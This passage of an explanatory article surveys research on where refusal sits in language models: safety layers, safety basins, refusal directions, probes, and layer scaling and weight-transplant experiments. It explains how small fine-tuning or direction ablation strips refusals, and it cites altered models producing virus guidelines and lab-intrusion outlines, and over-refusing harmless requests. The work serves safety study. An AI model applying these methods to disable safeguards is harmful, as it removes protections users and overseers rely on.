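# Safety layers and safety basins: where refusal sits in a language model's weights and how easily it is lost

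## Refusal, layers and weights: what the two claims say

Safety layers and safety basins are two descriptions of how the effects of safety training depend on a large language model's weights. A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and its weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine how it does this. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as writing a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. Researchers call this behavior refusal. Refusal is only part of what people mean by safety, but most experiments on both descriptions measure it because it is easy to provoke and count. Most of these experiments used open-weight models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

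According to work on safety layers, refusal depends more on some layers in the middle of the network than on others. Work on safety basins claims that refusal survives large random changes to the weights but disappears after much smaller changes produced by training. It is hard to tell whether the two claims describe the same structure, partly because researchers use "located" in several senses and partly because the usual methods of counting refusals are error-prone.

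### How a prompt becomes a refusal

A model first splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. There are 28 layers in one of the two architectures that Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, studied and 32 in the other. Each layer makes two additions to each token's vector. The attention part computes the first addition from the vectors of that token and all earlier tokens, and this is the only route by which information moves from one position in the text to another. The MLP part, a small feed-forward network, computes the second from the token's own vector as it stands after the first. In the account that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give of the process, the update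 for one token in one layer comes to

x′ = x + a + m, where a = Attn(this and all earlier vectors) and m = MLP(x + a).

Here x is the vector that enters the layer and x′ is the vector that leaves it. Each layer adds to x rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Because each part only adds to the stream, an experimenter can remove or alter one part's contribution and let the rest through, as Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) do in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. They also warn of a complication that recurs throughout this subject, which is that later parts can compensate for a missing contribution and make the removed part look less important than it was.

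After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Chat software wraps a user's request in fixed markers, the last of which open the assistant's turn. The first token of the answer therefore comes from the vector at the final marker, which lies outside the request. According to *COSMIC* (2025), activations at these markers are worth studying because they carry less of the request's subject matter and coincide with the computation that prepares the first token of the reply.

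The first token of a reply is a useful sign of refusal because refusals tend to start in similar ways. In Gemma 2B, they generally begin with "I", as in "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of a refusal without generating an answer. They add up the probabilities of the tokens that typically start a refusal to get P, then compute the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. For many purposes, we can then test whether a layer matters for refusal by checking whether a change in that layer alters the final vector at the position that predicts the first token.

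The opening of the answer does seem to matter for more than convenience. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) describes current safety alignment as shallow, meaning that it acts mainly on the first few tokens of the answer. But the shortcut has limits in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that refusal in these models depends on both the residual stream and the written reasoning, so a reading at one position misses part of the cause.

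### A model as a point in weight space

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which has few safeguards. Safety training then adjusts the base model's weights, step by step, to make refusals of harmful requests more probable, and this produces an aligned model. RealSafe-R1-7B, one of the aligned models in Zong and colleagues' study, went through safety training on about 15,000 examples, made up of some 10,000 plain harmful queries and 5,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals). An aligned model has the same architecture as its base model, with the same layers and matrices of the same shapes, but the numbers in those matrices are different. Fine-tuning, in which a customer or researcher trains the finished model further on a smaller dataset, changes those numbers again.

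Two such models differ only in their weights, so we can write each model's weights as one long list and treat the list as the coordinates of a point. Weight space is the space of all such points, with one dimension for each weight. The distance between two models is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights. The direction from one model to the other is the list of those differences. The alignment direction is the direction from a base model to its aligned counterpart.

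In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) move a model's weights along a direction and test the model at each step. The weights they test are θ + αd, where θ is the starting point, d the direction and α the step size. If θ is the weights of the base model Llama-2-7B and d is the chat model's weights minus the base model's, then α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the chat model, and values in between give blends of the two. For a random direction, they draw each coordinate of d from a Gaussian distribution, then rescale d in each layer to the length of that layer's weights. A step of α = 0.1 therefore changes each layer by a tenth of its own length.

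Any model breaks if its weights are changed enough, so comparing directions is not very useful unless the steps are the same length. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, therefore use steps of equal length for random directions, directions from fine-tuning and worst-case directions (the most damaging ones an optimizer finds).

Random noise can move a model a long way in total but almost no distance along any direction chosen beforehand. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of 7 billion weights changes no single weight much, but the whole step has a length of 0.01 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 840. Peng and colleagues give √(2/(πn)) as the typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions, and the same figure holds between a random direction and a fixed one. For 7 billion weights it is about 0.00001,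 so the step of 840 typically moves the model less than 0.01 along a fixed direction such as the alignment direction.

### The two claims and why neither implies the other

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports "a small set of contiguous layers in the middle of the model" that is crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones. More generally, the claim about layers is that the same intervention changes refusal more when applied to some middle bands of layers than when applied to bands of equal size elsewhere. This can be true even if outer layers also affect refusal.

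The claim about basins concerns the whole of weight space: the region around an aligned model where refusal survives is wide in most directions and very thin in a few. Peng and colleagues called the region in which random changes leave refusal intact the safety basin, and they found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples moves a model out of it. Stating the claim precisely requires a radius r. In nearly all random directions, a model that moves by less than r refuses about as often as before, but training finds some directions in which a move shorter than r removes refusal.

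A toy model shows that the two claims are logically separate. In it, a network of 32 layers refuses whenever the layers' contributions toward refusal add up to more than 10. Every layer contributes 0.32, for a total of 10.24. No layer matters more than another, so the claim about layers is false. If each contribution changes at random by about 0.01, the changes mostly cancel, the total shifts by about 0.06, and the network still refuses. If training instead lowers every contribution by 0.01, the total drops to 9.92 and the network stops refusing. As the claim about basins describes, changes of the same size in each layer can preserve refusal or remove it, depending on whether they cancel or add up.

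If four middle layers instead contribute 5 each and the other 28 contribute nothing, the total is 20. The claim about layers is now true and the claim about fragility is false, because the coordinated reduction that ended refusal before now makes no difference. Evidence that refusal sits in a few layers therefore does not by itself show that it is fragile, or vice versa.

The spread-out case may occur in real models. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) tested a Llama model by patching, which means replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Patching attention heads (the units that make up an attention part) one at a time rarely changed the outcome. The most effective heads each turned 3 of 49 mistaken refusals into answers, and none did so for any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. The paper suggests that circuits extending over many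 layers may be responsible. However, ten harmful cases are very few, and the result fits equally well with a concentrated mechanism in which neighboring heads duplicate one another.

Zong and colleagues propose a link between the two claims. They argue that if a small share of the weights carries a disproportionate share of refusal, an update aimed at those weights can do great damage, which would plausibly explain why fine-tuning undoes safety training so easily. The argument also assumes that harmful fine-tuning changes those weights in the damaging direction, and their transplants of weights between models do not test this assumption.

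### Three meanings of "located"

A claim that refusal is located in layers 10 to 14, for example, could mean that activations in those layers distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, that interfering with those layers changes whether the model refuses, or that the weight changes from safety training are in those layers. Each meaning requires a different kind of experiment to test, and the results often conflict.

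Distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts is the weakest of the three. Researchers commonly test it by fitting a probe, a simple classifier that works from a layer's activations, and reporting its AUROC. This is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reported an AUROC of at least 0.997 at every layer where it later intervened, so the score cannot single out any of them. But removing the difference between harmful and harmless prompts from the activations lowered the study's measure of the model's lean toward refusal by only 0.10 at layer 8, compared with 7.07 at layer 16.

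Removing the difference from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the measure by 6.01, or 85 percent of the effect at layer 16. Removing it from layer 8 alone seems to have little effect, perhaps because later layers compensate. Intervening on one layer shows what the model needs at that point, but not necessarily where it computes refusal.

In text models too, a wide separation between harmful and harmless prompts at a layer does not guarantee that intervening there will control refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the two kinds of prompt were farthest apart in layers 6 to 10 of Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 7, where the gap was about 2.5 standard deviations, no strength of intervention could both suppress refusal of harmful prompts and induce refusal of harmless ones. Intervening at layer 10 did both, leaving no refusals on harmful prompts and 94 percent refusals on harmless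 ones. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, grouped nearby activations into regions and intervened on the regions that held only harmful prompts. At layer 14, this raised the share of harmful requests answered from zero to 0.88 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.91 in Llama-3.1-8B. At the layers where the two kinds of prompt separated most cleanly, the share reached only 0.22 and 0.16.

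The natural explanation is that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Of the harmful prompts that Rumbelow's two models answered, 32 of 34 in Gemma and 75 of 78 in Llama still fell in regions that contained only harmful prompts. *SafeDepth* (2026) reaches the same view. A probe could detect harmful intent at an intermediate layer, with an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16, but skipping or restoring a single later layer could reverse the outcome for some prompts.

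Where safety training stored its changes is a separate question. Zong and colleagues test this by copying weights from an aligned model into its base model and counting the refusals that appear. They state that this locates stored information but does not show how the model uses it in computation. A layer could be essential to refusal even if safety training barely changed it, because refusal relies on something the base model already computed there. Rumbelow's measurements support this possibility. Before instruction tuning, the base Llama model placed between 23 and 53 percent of harmful prompts in wholly harmful regions at layers 10 to 14. After tuning, the figure was at least 98 percent from layer 12 onwards.

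Researchers who edit facts in language models met a similar problem earlier. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers where editing a fact worked with the layers identified by causal tracing, a search for the activations on which recalling the fact depends. After accounting for the choice of edit layer, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variation in editing success. Refusal may behave differently from facts, but anyone who hopes to protect it by guarding the layers where activations or interventions locate it has to show that guarding those layers works.

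### Counting refusals

The standard metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts on which the model either fails to refuse or gives a harmful answer, depending on the definition. The two definitions can classify the same response differently.

Arditi and colleagues test for refusal by keyword matching. They search each answer for twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and count a match anywhere in the text as a refusal. This is fast and works well on stock refusals, but it misclassifies some other answers. An altered Qwen 72B began by declining and then outlined how to get into a secure laboratory, which the test counts as a refusal. An altered Llama-3 70B, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, politely explained that the Earth is round, which the test counts as a success for the attacker. Peng and colleagues found a third kind of error when they gave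 a base model the chat version's template. The model repeated the safety instructions it had received, and the keyword detector counted the repetition as a refusal.

For experiments that damage the weights, incoherent answers are the most serious problem. At α = 0.5 and α = −0.5, the farthest points of Peng and colleagues' random walk, Llama-2-7B-chat produced strings of disconnected words. These contain no refusal phrase, so they count as successful attacks in the ASR even though they are useless. At α = −0.25 the same model wrote fluent guidelines for creating viruses, so the loss of refusal there was real. A high ASR far from the starting point can therefore reflect either a loss of refusal or incoherent output, and telling them apart requires reading the answers.

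A judge model is a second language model that tests for harm by labelling each answer safe or unsafe. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 alongside their keyword count, and its labels were more sensible than the count in both of the cases above. But a judge also labels evasive, mistaken and empty answers as safe, so a broken model may look cautious. When Rumbelow intervened on the final layer of Llama, almost all the outputs were empty, so the low compliance rate there is not evidence that refusal was intact. A judge does not reliably filter out nonsense either. Siu and colleagues score with Llama Guard 3, but they chose a different measure for the first stage of their search because incoherent outputs can inflate the ASR.

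Human readers can apply a finer definition of refusal. Zong and colleagues read every answer and counted it as a refusal only if it explicitly rejected the request because of the request's harmful or unethical implications. They put answers that were harmless but did not refuse in a separate category. Reading answers by hand limits the sample size. Most of their conditions had at most 30 prompts, and with 30 prompts a refusal rate near one half has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

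None of these methods is enough if the prompts are all harmful, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones, as when someone asks how to kill a stuck computer process. After Arditi and colleagues added a vector associated with refusal to the activations of Gemma 7B, the model refused even to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Researchers who report more refusal after changing a model therefore also have to report refusals of harmless prompts.

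Even both rates together are not enough to tell why a model has stopped refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the model may have lost its representation of harm, or may have kept it and stopped acting on it. Refusal rates look the same in either case, but the first would call for more or better safety data and the second for repairing the step from recognition to refusal.

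## Comparing activations layer by layer

To tell whether a model has stopped recognizing harm or has only stopped acting on it, researchers examine its activations. The simplest method is to run the unchanged model on harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations at each layer, and look for the layer where the two sets begin to differ. The answer depends on how researchers measure the difference. If they use the average angle between activations, the difference first appears at the start of a middle band of layers, and only in aligned models. Trained classifiers detect a difference within the first few layers, even in base models.

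### Angles between pairs of prompts

The case for safety layers in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* begins with pairs of prompts. For every prompt, the researchers take the vector at the last position from each layer in turn. They pair normal prompts with other normal prompts, and normal prompts with malicious ones. For the two vectors u and v of a pair at a given layer, they compute the cosine similarity,

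cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then average over all pairs of the same kind. Converting the cosine to the angle θ makes small differences easier to see, because the cosine hardly moves when two vectors are nearly parallel. Cosines of 0.99 and 0.98 correspond to angles of about 8 and 11.5 degrees.

The normal–normal pairs serve as a baseline. Any two prompts differ in topic and wording, so their vectors will be some angle apart even when both requests are harmless. The quantity of interest is how much larger the angle is, on average, when one of the two prompts is malicious:

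gap at layer l = mean angle of normal–malicious pairs − mean angle of normal–normal pairs.

In the first layers of an aligned model, the two averages are almost equal. At some later layer a gap opens between them, widens over the next few layers, and then levels off. The researchers take the layers between where the gap opens and where it levels off as their first estimate of the safety layers, then refine that estimate by scaling layer weights.

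The base models tested showed no such gap, so it seems to come from training after pretraining. Comparing a chat model with a base model does not isolate the effect of safety training, because the chat model has usually also learned to follow instructions and to answer in a certain style.

### Classifiers find a difference much earlier

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, also took the vector at the last position in every layer, but they trained classifiers on these vectors to tell malicious prompts from normal ones. They used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits a flat boundary between the classes, and a small neural network with 100 neurons. The malicious prompts came from three public collections, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. In five model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy on held-out prompts was near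 chance before the first layer, close to 80 percent after it, and above 95 percent a few layers later. Accuracy was about the same for base models as for chat models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining and that alignment only connects these concepts to refusal.

How early the difference appears depends even on which of the two classifiers is used. In a version of the test with three classes (normal, malicious and jailbreak prompts), the SVM scored 0.318 after the first layer of Mistral-7B v0.2, about chance, while the small network scored 0.973. By the fifth layer, both scored 0.996.

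The early difference also probably has little to do with ethics. Prompts from different sources differ in wording, and a classifier can use those differences to separate them in any network that carries the words forward, whether or not the network has a concept of harm. In the chat format, the last token is the same marker for every prompt, so its embedding contains nothing about the request and no classifier could do better than chance before the first layer. The chance-level results that Zhou and colleagues cite are therefore not proof that their classifiers do not overfit.

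A classifier that uses only the prompt's text is a better control. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained one on the frequencies of words and two-word phrases. Wording alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data, compared with at least 0.998 for classifiers that read the activations of 15 chat models.

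They then built a harder test from 2,248 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong class. Some were harmful requests with an argument that made them sound legitimate, and others were harmless instructions with a violent-sounding word added. A linear probe on activations at the end of the request reached only 0.809, even after training on 2,000 examples per class. A comparable classifier on sentence embeddings from a separate model reached 0.794. On the requests with persuasive framing, the probe was ahead by 0.11, and it was ahead in all 15 models. The models therefore appear to have a representation of harm that goes beyond wording, but near-perfect accuracy on ordinary prompts greatly overstates how good it is.

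The three-class test does not support Zhou and colleagues' further conclusion that jailbreaks do not deceive the early layers. A classifier with a separate class for jailbreaks only has to tell them apart from other prompts, which is easy if the attack adds a recognizable suffix. It could do so perfectly even if the model represented every jailbreak as harmless.

### How both results can hold

An average angle reflects every difference between two vectors, but a classifier can use one direction and ignore the rest. Suppose each prompt's vector has a part of length 10 that all prompts share and a part of length 5 that is specific to that prompt and points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. Malicious prompts also have a part of length 1 in one fixed direction. If we treat these parts as perpendicular, the cosine is 100/125 = 0.8 for a normal–normal pair and 100/√(125 × 126) ≈ 0.797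 for a normal–malicious pair. The angles are 36.9 and 37.2 degrees, and a gap of 0.3 degrees would be practically invisible on a plot. Along the fixed direction, however, the prompt-specific parts have a standard deviation of only about 5/√4096 ≈ 0.08. The malicious part is more than 12 times that long, so a classifier that finds this direction will make almost no mistakes.

If further training lengthens the mark from 1 to 5, the second cosine falls to 100/√(125 × 150) ≈ 0.73 and the gap grows to about 6 degrees, but the classifier has no room to improve. A base model can therefore have a difference that a classifier can read but no visible gap, and alignment can enlarge a distinction that pretraining left small. Rumbelow's comparison of a base and a tuned Llama model fits this account, since tuning sharpened a partial separation.

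The gap may also reflect something new, the preparation of a reply. Refusals start in similar ways, so once a model begins to prepare one, the vectors for malicious prompts should move in a common direction away from those for normal prompts. A base model rarely refuses, so it would show no such movement. Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this reading. It used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into tokens as if it had come from the last layer. Between about layers 16 and 24 of the 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat, normal prompts produced words with a positive tone and malicious prompts produced negative ones. The base model produced neutral words such as "answer" for both.

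They also measured how uniform these middle-layer words were from one malicious prompt to the next. Models with more uniform words were harder to jailbreak, with a correlation of −0.81 between uniformity and jailbreak success. But they list only seven chat models, and one of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, had the second-highest uniformity yet an attack success rate of 48 percent on malicious prompts without any jailbreak.

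### Harmless prompts that models refuse

Harmless prompts that models tend to refuse are a useful test because they separate harm from refusal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, repeated the classifier experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both an SVM and a small network again separated 100 malicious prompts from 100 harmless ones with high accuracy across the layers. The researchers then gave the trained classifiers 100 prompts from a collection of over-refused requests, and the classifiers treated these much like malicious prompts. In Llama-3, the logit lens produced a mixture of words such as "sure" and "unfortunately" for the over-refused prompts.

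Zhang and colleagues infer that the models cannot properly distinguish over-refused prompts from malicious ones, which is one possible reading. But they had removed every over-refused prompt from the harmless training examples, so the classifiers never saw a harmless request that the model would refuse. The classifiers could have learned to detect harm, alarming words or an upcoming refusal, and any of these would lead them to group over-refused prompts with malicious ones.

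### Recognizing harm and preparing to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to tell harmfulness and refusal apart by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last marker of the chat template. The model has processed the whole request at both positions, but removing the markers between them makes a chat model refuse much less often, according to their LessWrong post about the work. They therefore suspected that refusal takes shape at the markers.

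Zhao and colleagues computed the center of the activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and the center for harmless prompts that it answered. They then checked which center was closer to each harmful prompt that it answered and each harmless prompt that it refused. At the end of the request, the harmful prompts were closer to the harmful center and the harmless prompts to the harmless center. At the last marker this reversed, and prompts grouped by whether the model would refuse them. If this is right, the classifiers in the over-refusal study may have been detecting refusal, since they read the last position. Zhao and colleagues also found that malicious fine-tuning made models accept harmful instructions but left the harm signal largely unchanged, so the models apparently still represented the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

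Each position yields a direction. Zhao and colleagues reported in slides for a conference talk that the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests. To show that the directions do different things, the researchers followed each request with a question that asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The usual answer for a harmless request is "No". Adding the harm direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

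The first half of this result is more convincing than the second. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but a push toward refusal would also make a word like "No" more likely, so an unchanged "No" does not show that the model's judgment of the request was intact. A reader raised a related point on LessWrong, and the authors replied that the direction may act at a shallow level, by eliciting words associated with refusal.

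Mishra and colleagues tested the separation without steering and on many more models. They used a score that Zhao's group had proposed for detecting harm, which averages over all layers how much closer a prompt's activations are to the typical harmful prompt than to the typical harmless one. For each pair of models A and B, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π(A) be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's own refusals on these prompts, and π(B) the same for B. Their statistic is

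Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1.

If both models' scores depended only on the request, and in the same way, whatever helped predict A's refusals would hurt the prediction of B's equally, and Π would be 0. A positive Π means that each model's score follows that model's own behavior. For comparison, the probability that the model's first token starts a refusal gave a Π of 0.45.

The median Π over 78 pairs of models was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the last marker. This confirms the difference between the positions fairly well, although the measure would miss a tendency to refuse that all the models shared. When the researchers measured Π at the last marker one layer at a time, it was at most 0.01 in the first 30 percent of the network and between 0.23 and 0.26 in the last 30 percent. On the reworded prompts, the rise began 40 to 50 percent of the way through. A model's own decision therefore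 becomes readable near the middle, well after the layers where classifiers first separate harmful from harmless prompts.

Studies of individual models agree that the harm and refusal signals differ late in the network but disagree about the middle layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only some of its MLP subnetworks) and found the harm signal strongest at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. This growth probably exaggerates how late refusal arises, because vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer as layers add to them. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, *HARC* (2026) reports that the harm and refusal directions are closest to each other around layer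 12 and diverge through layers 20 to 28. The disagreement may come partly from the models and partly from how each study constructs its directions.

### The layer of the refusal direction

The best-known direction of this kind is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They computed one candidate for each layer and each template marker after the request, in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the candidate whose removal reduced refusal most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts and removing it barely changed the model's other output. The chosen layer ranged from 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, and in eight of the 13 models it lay between 50 and 65 percent of the model's depth. The depth varied even within the Llama-2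 family, from 44 percent at 7B to 65 percent at 13B and 26 percent at 70B.

These numbers give only limited support for the importance of middle layers, because the search excluded the last fifth of every network. Arditi and colleagues excluded those layers to avoid directions that merely represent an opening word such as "I". This was sensible for their purpose, but it meant they could not have found a later layer. The layer chosen for Qwen 72B is close to the cutoff. They also removed the direction from all layers, not only the one where they had measured it. The chosen layer is where the difference of means gave the most useful estimate of the direction, but the direction may influence refusal at other layers.

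Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that refusal does not depend on a single direction. Using gradient descent on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of directions in which any mixture with positive weights also controls refusal. This adds little evidence about depth, because they trained their single directions at the layer Arditi's method had already selected, to make the comparison with that method fair. They note that many difference-of-means directions, especially in Qwen2.5, have side effects too large to be useful. Their own method can target any layer while limiting such effects, so a layer that Arditi's search rejected may still contain a usable refusal direction.

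### From a readable difference to the weights behind it

A difference can become readable at a later layer than the one whose weights compute it. Suppose early layers detect, at the end of the request, that the request is harmful, and the attention part of layer 12 copies this result to the last position. The angle gap at that position then opens at layer 12, although the weights that detected the harm are in earlier layers. A difference can also remain readable long after the last layer that contributed to it.

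A model also does not always act on what it represents, as Rumbelow's results suggested. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped a growing share of an OLMo model's moral representations between prompts. The effect on the model's moral judgments kept increasing, but the effect on refusal leveled off after the first direction, the one for harm. A probe could read the remaining moral information, but that information seems to have had little further influence on refusal.

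Cosines are an unreliable guide to a layer's importance in other settings too. Researchers often use them to decide which layers to remove from a model, but *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) showed that they are poor predictors of how much performance falls when a layer is removed. That result concerns general performance and a different use of the cosine, so it does not refute the angle analysis. But it makes it risky to assume that refusal depends most on the layers where the gap widens, unless someone has changed those layers and counted the refusals.

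## Scaling, removing and transplanting layers

Testing whether refusal depends on the layers where the activation gap opens requires changing those layers and counting refusals. Researchers have amplified bands of layers, copied weights from an aligned model into its base model, and deleted layers or much smaller groups of weights. In Llama and Mistral models, these experiments fairly consistently suggest that the first half of the network matters more for refusal than the second. The results differ on which part of the first half matters most and whether attention or MLP weights contribute more, and some of these differences come from the experiments rather than the models.

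### Amplifying a band of layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* starts with the band of layers over which the angle gap opens and then levels off, and adjusts the band's edges using a behavioral test. The researchers multiply the weights in this band only by a constant factor α, close to 1, and count how many of 721 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts the model refuses. Some of these prompts, for example, contain a dangerous-looking verb. The researchers then move one edge of the band a layer at a time, recounting after each move, until the count peaks. They take the band with the highest count as the final set of safety layers.

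Amplifying a layer that promotes refusal should make the model more cautious, so extending the band over such a layer should raise the number of refusals. Once the band includes layers that contribute little to safety, the researchers argue, amplification dilutes the share of safety-related weights and the number falls again. Harmless prompts suit the search because an aligned model already refuses most plainly harmful ones, which leaves little room for refusals to increase. Scaling by factors below 1 makes the models less safe.

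Even a factor close to 1 can be a bigger change than it sounds. A factor of 1.2 changes each scaled weight by a fifth of its value. If it applies to every matrix in a layer, the effects compound because the signal passes through two scaled matrices in the attention part and three in the MLP part. The layer then adds roughly 1.4 times its usual attention contribution and 1.7 times its usual MLP contribution.

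The search gave the following bands for four chat models. The positions are layer numbers divided by the number of layers in the model.

| Model | Layers in model | Safety layers | Position in network | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 19–38% | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 19–44% | 28% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6–11 | 33–61% | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 | 34–47% | 16% |

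Only Gemma's band is centered near the middle of the network. The other three end before the halfway point, and the two Llama bands start less than a fifth of the way in. The bands cover between a sixth and a third of the layers. In Llama-2-7B, the layer that Arditi and colleagues selected for the refusal direction is at the upper edge of the band, 44 percent of the way through the network. That would make sense if the layers in the band build up the direction and later layers act on it.

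The scaling test cannot establish the claim by Li's group that these layers are crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones. If amplifying the layers improved that distinction, the model should refuse fewer harmless prompts. Instead, it refuses more, as it would if amplification simply made it more likely to refuse any prompt, or if the layers were a crude detector that reacts to alarming words. The over-refusal count therefore shows that the layers influence refusal, but not whether they recognize harm or turn that recognition into a refusal.

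A peak could also appear because each layer added to the band takes the model farther from its trained weights, and a model that has moved far enough stops writing coherent refusals, whichever layers are responsible for refusal. The edges of the band may therefore partly reflect how much amplification the model can undergo before it stops writing coherently. A search that starts at the activation gap and moves one edge at a time can find the best band nearby but could miss a separate one elsewhere. Scaling bands of equal length throughout the network would be a fairer test of whether the middle layers have a special role in refusal.

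### Copying weights into a base model

Zong and colleagues instead started with a model that answered harmful requests and looked for the weights that would make it refuse.

The experiments used two pairs of models, each consisting of an aligned model and its base. The first pair is RealSafe-R1-7B and its base, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The second is saferlhf_ultra_sft, a 32-layer Llama model, and its base, Llama-3.1-8B. The RealSafe pair isolates safety training fairly well, because its base had already learned to reason and follow instructions. The Llama pair may not, because the paper lists the base as Llama-3.1-8B but describes the aligned model as a fine-tuned version of the instruct variant, so the copied weights may also carry general instruction tuning.

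The researchers built hybrids by replacing chosen matrices in the base model with the corresponding ones from the aligned model. One hybrid received all the attention matrices and another all the MLP matrices. Others received both kinds from the first, middle or last five layers, or from half of the network. The researchers also divided the MLP weights into blocks of four consecutive layers, numbered from layer 0, and copied these blocks singly and in combination.

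They tested the hybrids only on harmful prompts that the aligned model had refused and the base model had answered. The base model should therefore refuse about 0 percent of them and the aligned model about 100 percent, and a hybrid's refusal rate measures how much of that difference the copied weights recover. They chose harmless prompts in a similar way to measure over-refusal. Their largest test used 100 prompts of each kind and covered only the RealSafe pair.

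| Weights copied from RealSafe-R1-7B | Refusals of 100 harmful prompts | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| First half | 24 | 4 |
| Second half | 44 | 7 |
| MLP weights of layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
| MLP weights of layers 20–23 | 11 | 0 |

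The MLP hybrids also refused more prompts than the attention hybrids in smaller tests with 30 prompts each from TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. In the RealSafe pair, the MLP hybrid refused 19, 17 and 27 prompts respectively, and the attention hybrid refused 5, 2 and 10. In the Llama pair, the MLP hybrid refused 21, 4 and 17, and the attention hybrid refused 5, 0 and 0. The differences are too large and consistent to be chance.

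Part of this difference, however, reflects how many weights the researchers copied. The MLP parts of the Qwen architecture behind RealSafe hold about seven times as many weights as the attention parts, and those of Llama-3.1-8B about four times as many. On the 100 prompts, the MLP hybrid refused 7.6 times as often as the attention hybrid, so the two recovered almost the same amount of refusal per copied weight. Refusals do not have to grow in proportion to the number of weights, so this does not show that the two kinds of weights are equally important. But the experiment gives stronger support to the claim that MLP weights carry more transferable refusal in total than to the claim that they carry more per weight.

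Transplanting the MLP weights also transferred much of the aligned model's over-refusal. In the RealSafe pair, the hybrid with all of the aligned model's MLP weights refused 33 of the 100 harmless prompts. The corresponding Llama hybrid refused none of the harmless TwinPrompt prompts, but only five had passed the filter.

### How much of refusal is in layers 8 to 11?

The paper's claim about depth rests mainly on a greedy search over MLP blocks. Starting from the base model, the search tries copying each block and keeps the one that adds the most refusals. It then repeats this step with the remaining blocks until it has copied them all. Ties go to the block that produces more safe answers that aren't refusals. Zong and colleagues ran the search on three collections of prompts for each pair of models, and all six searches selected layers 8 to 11 first.

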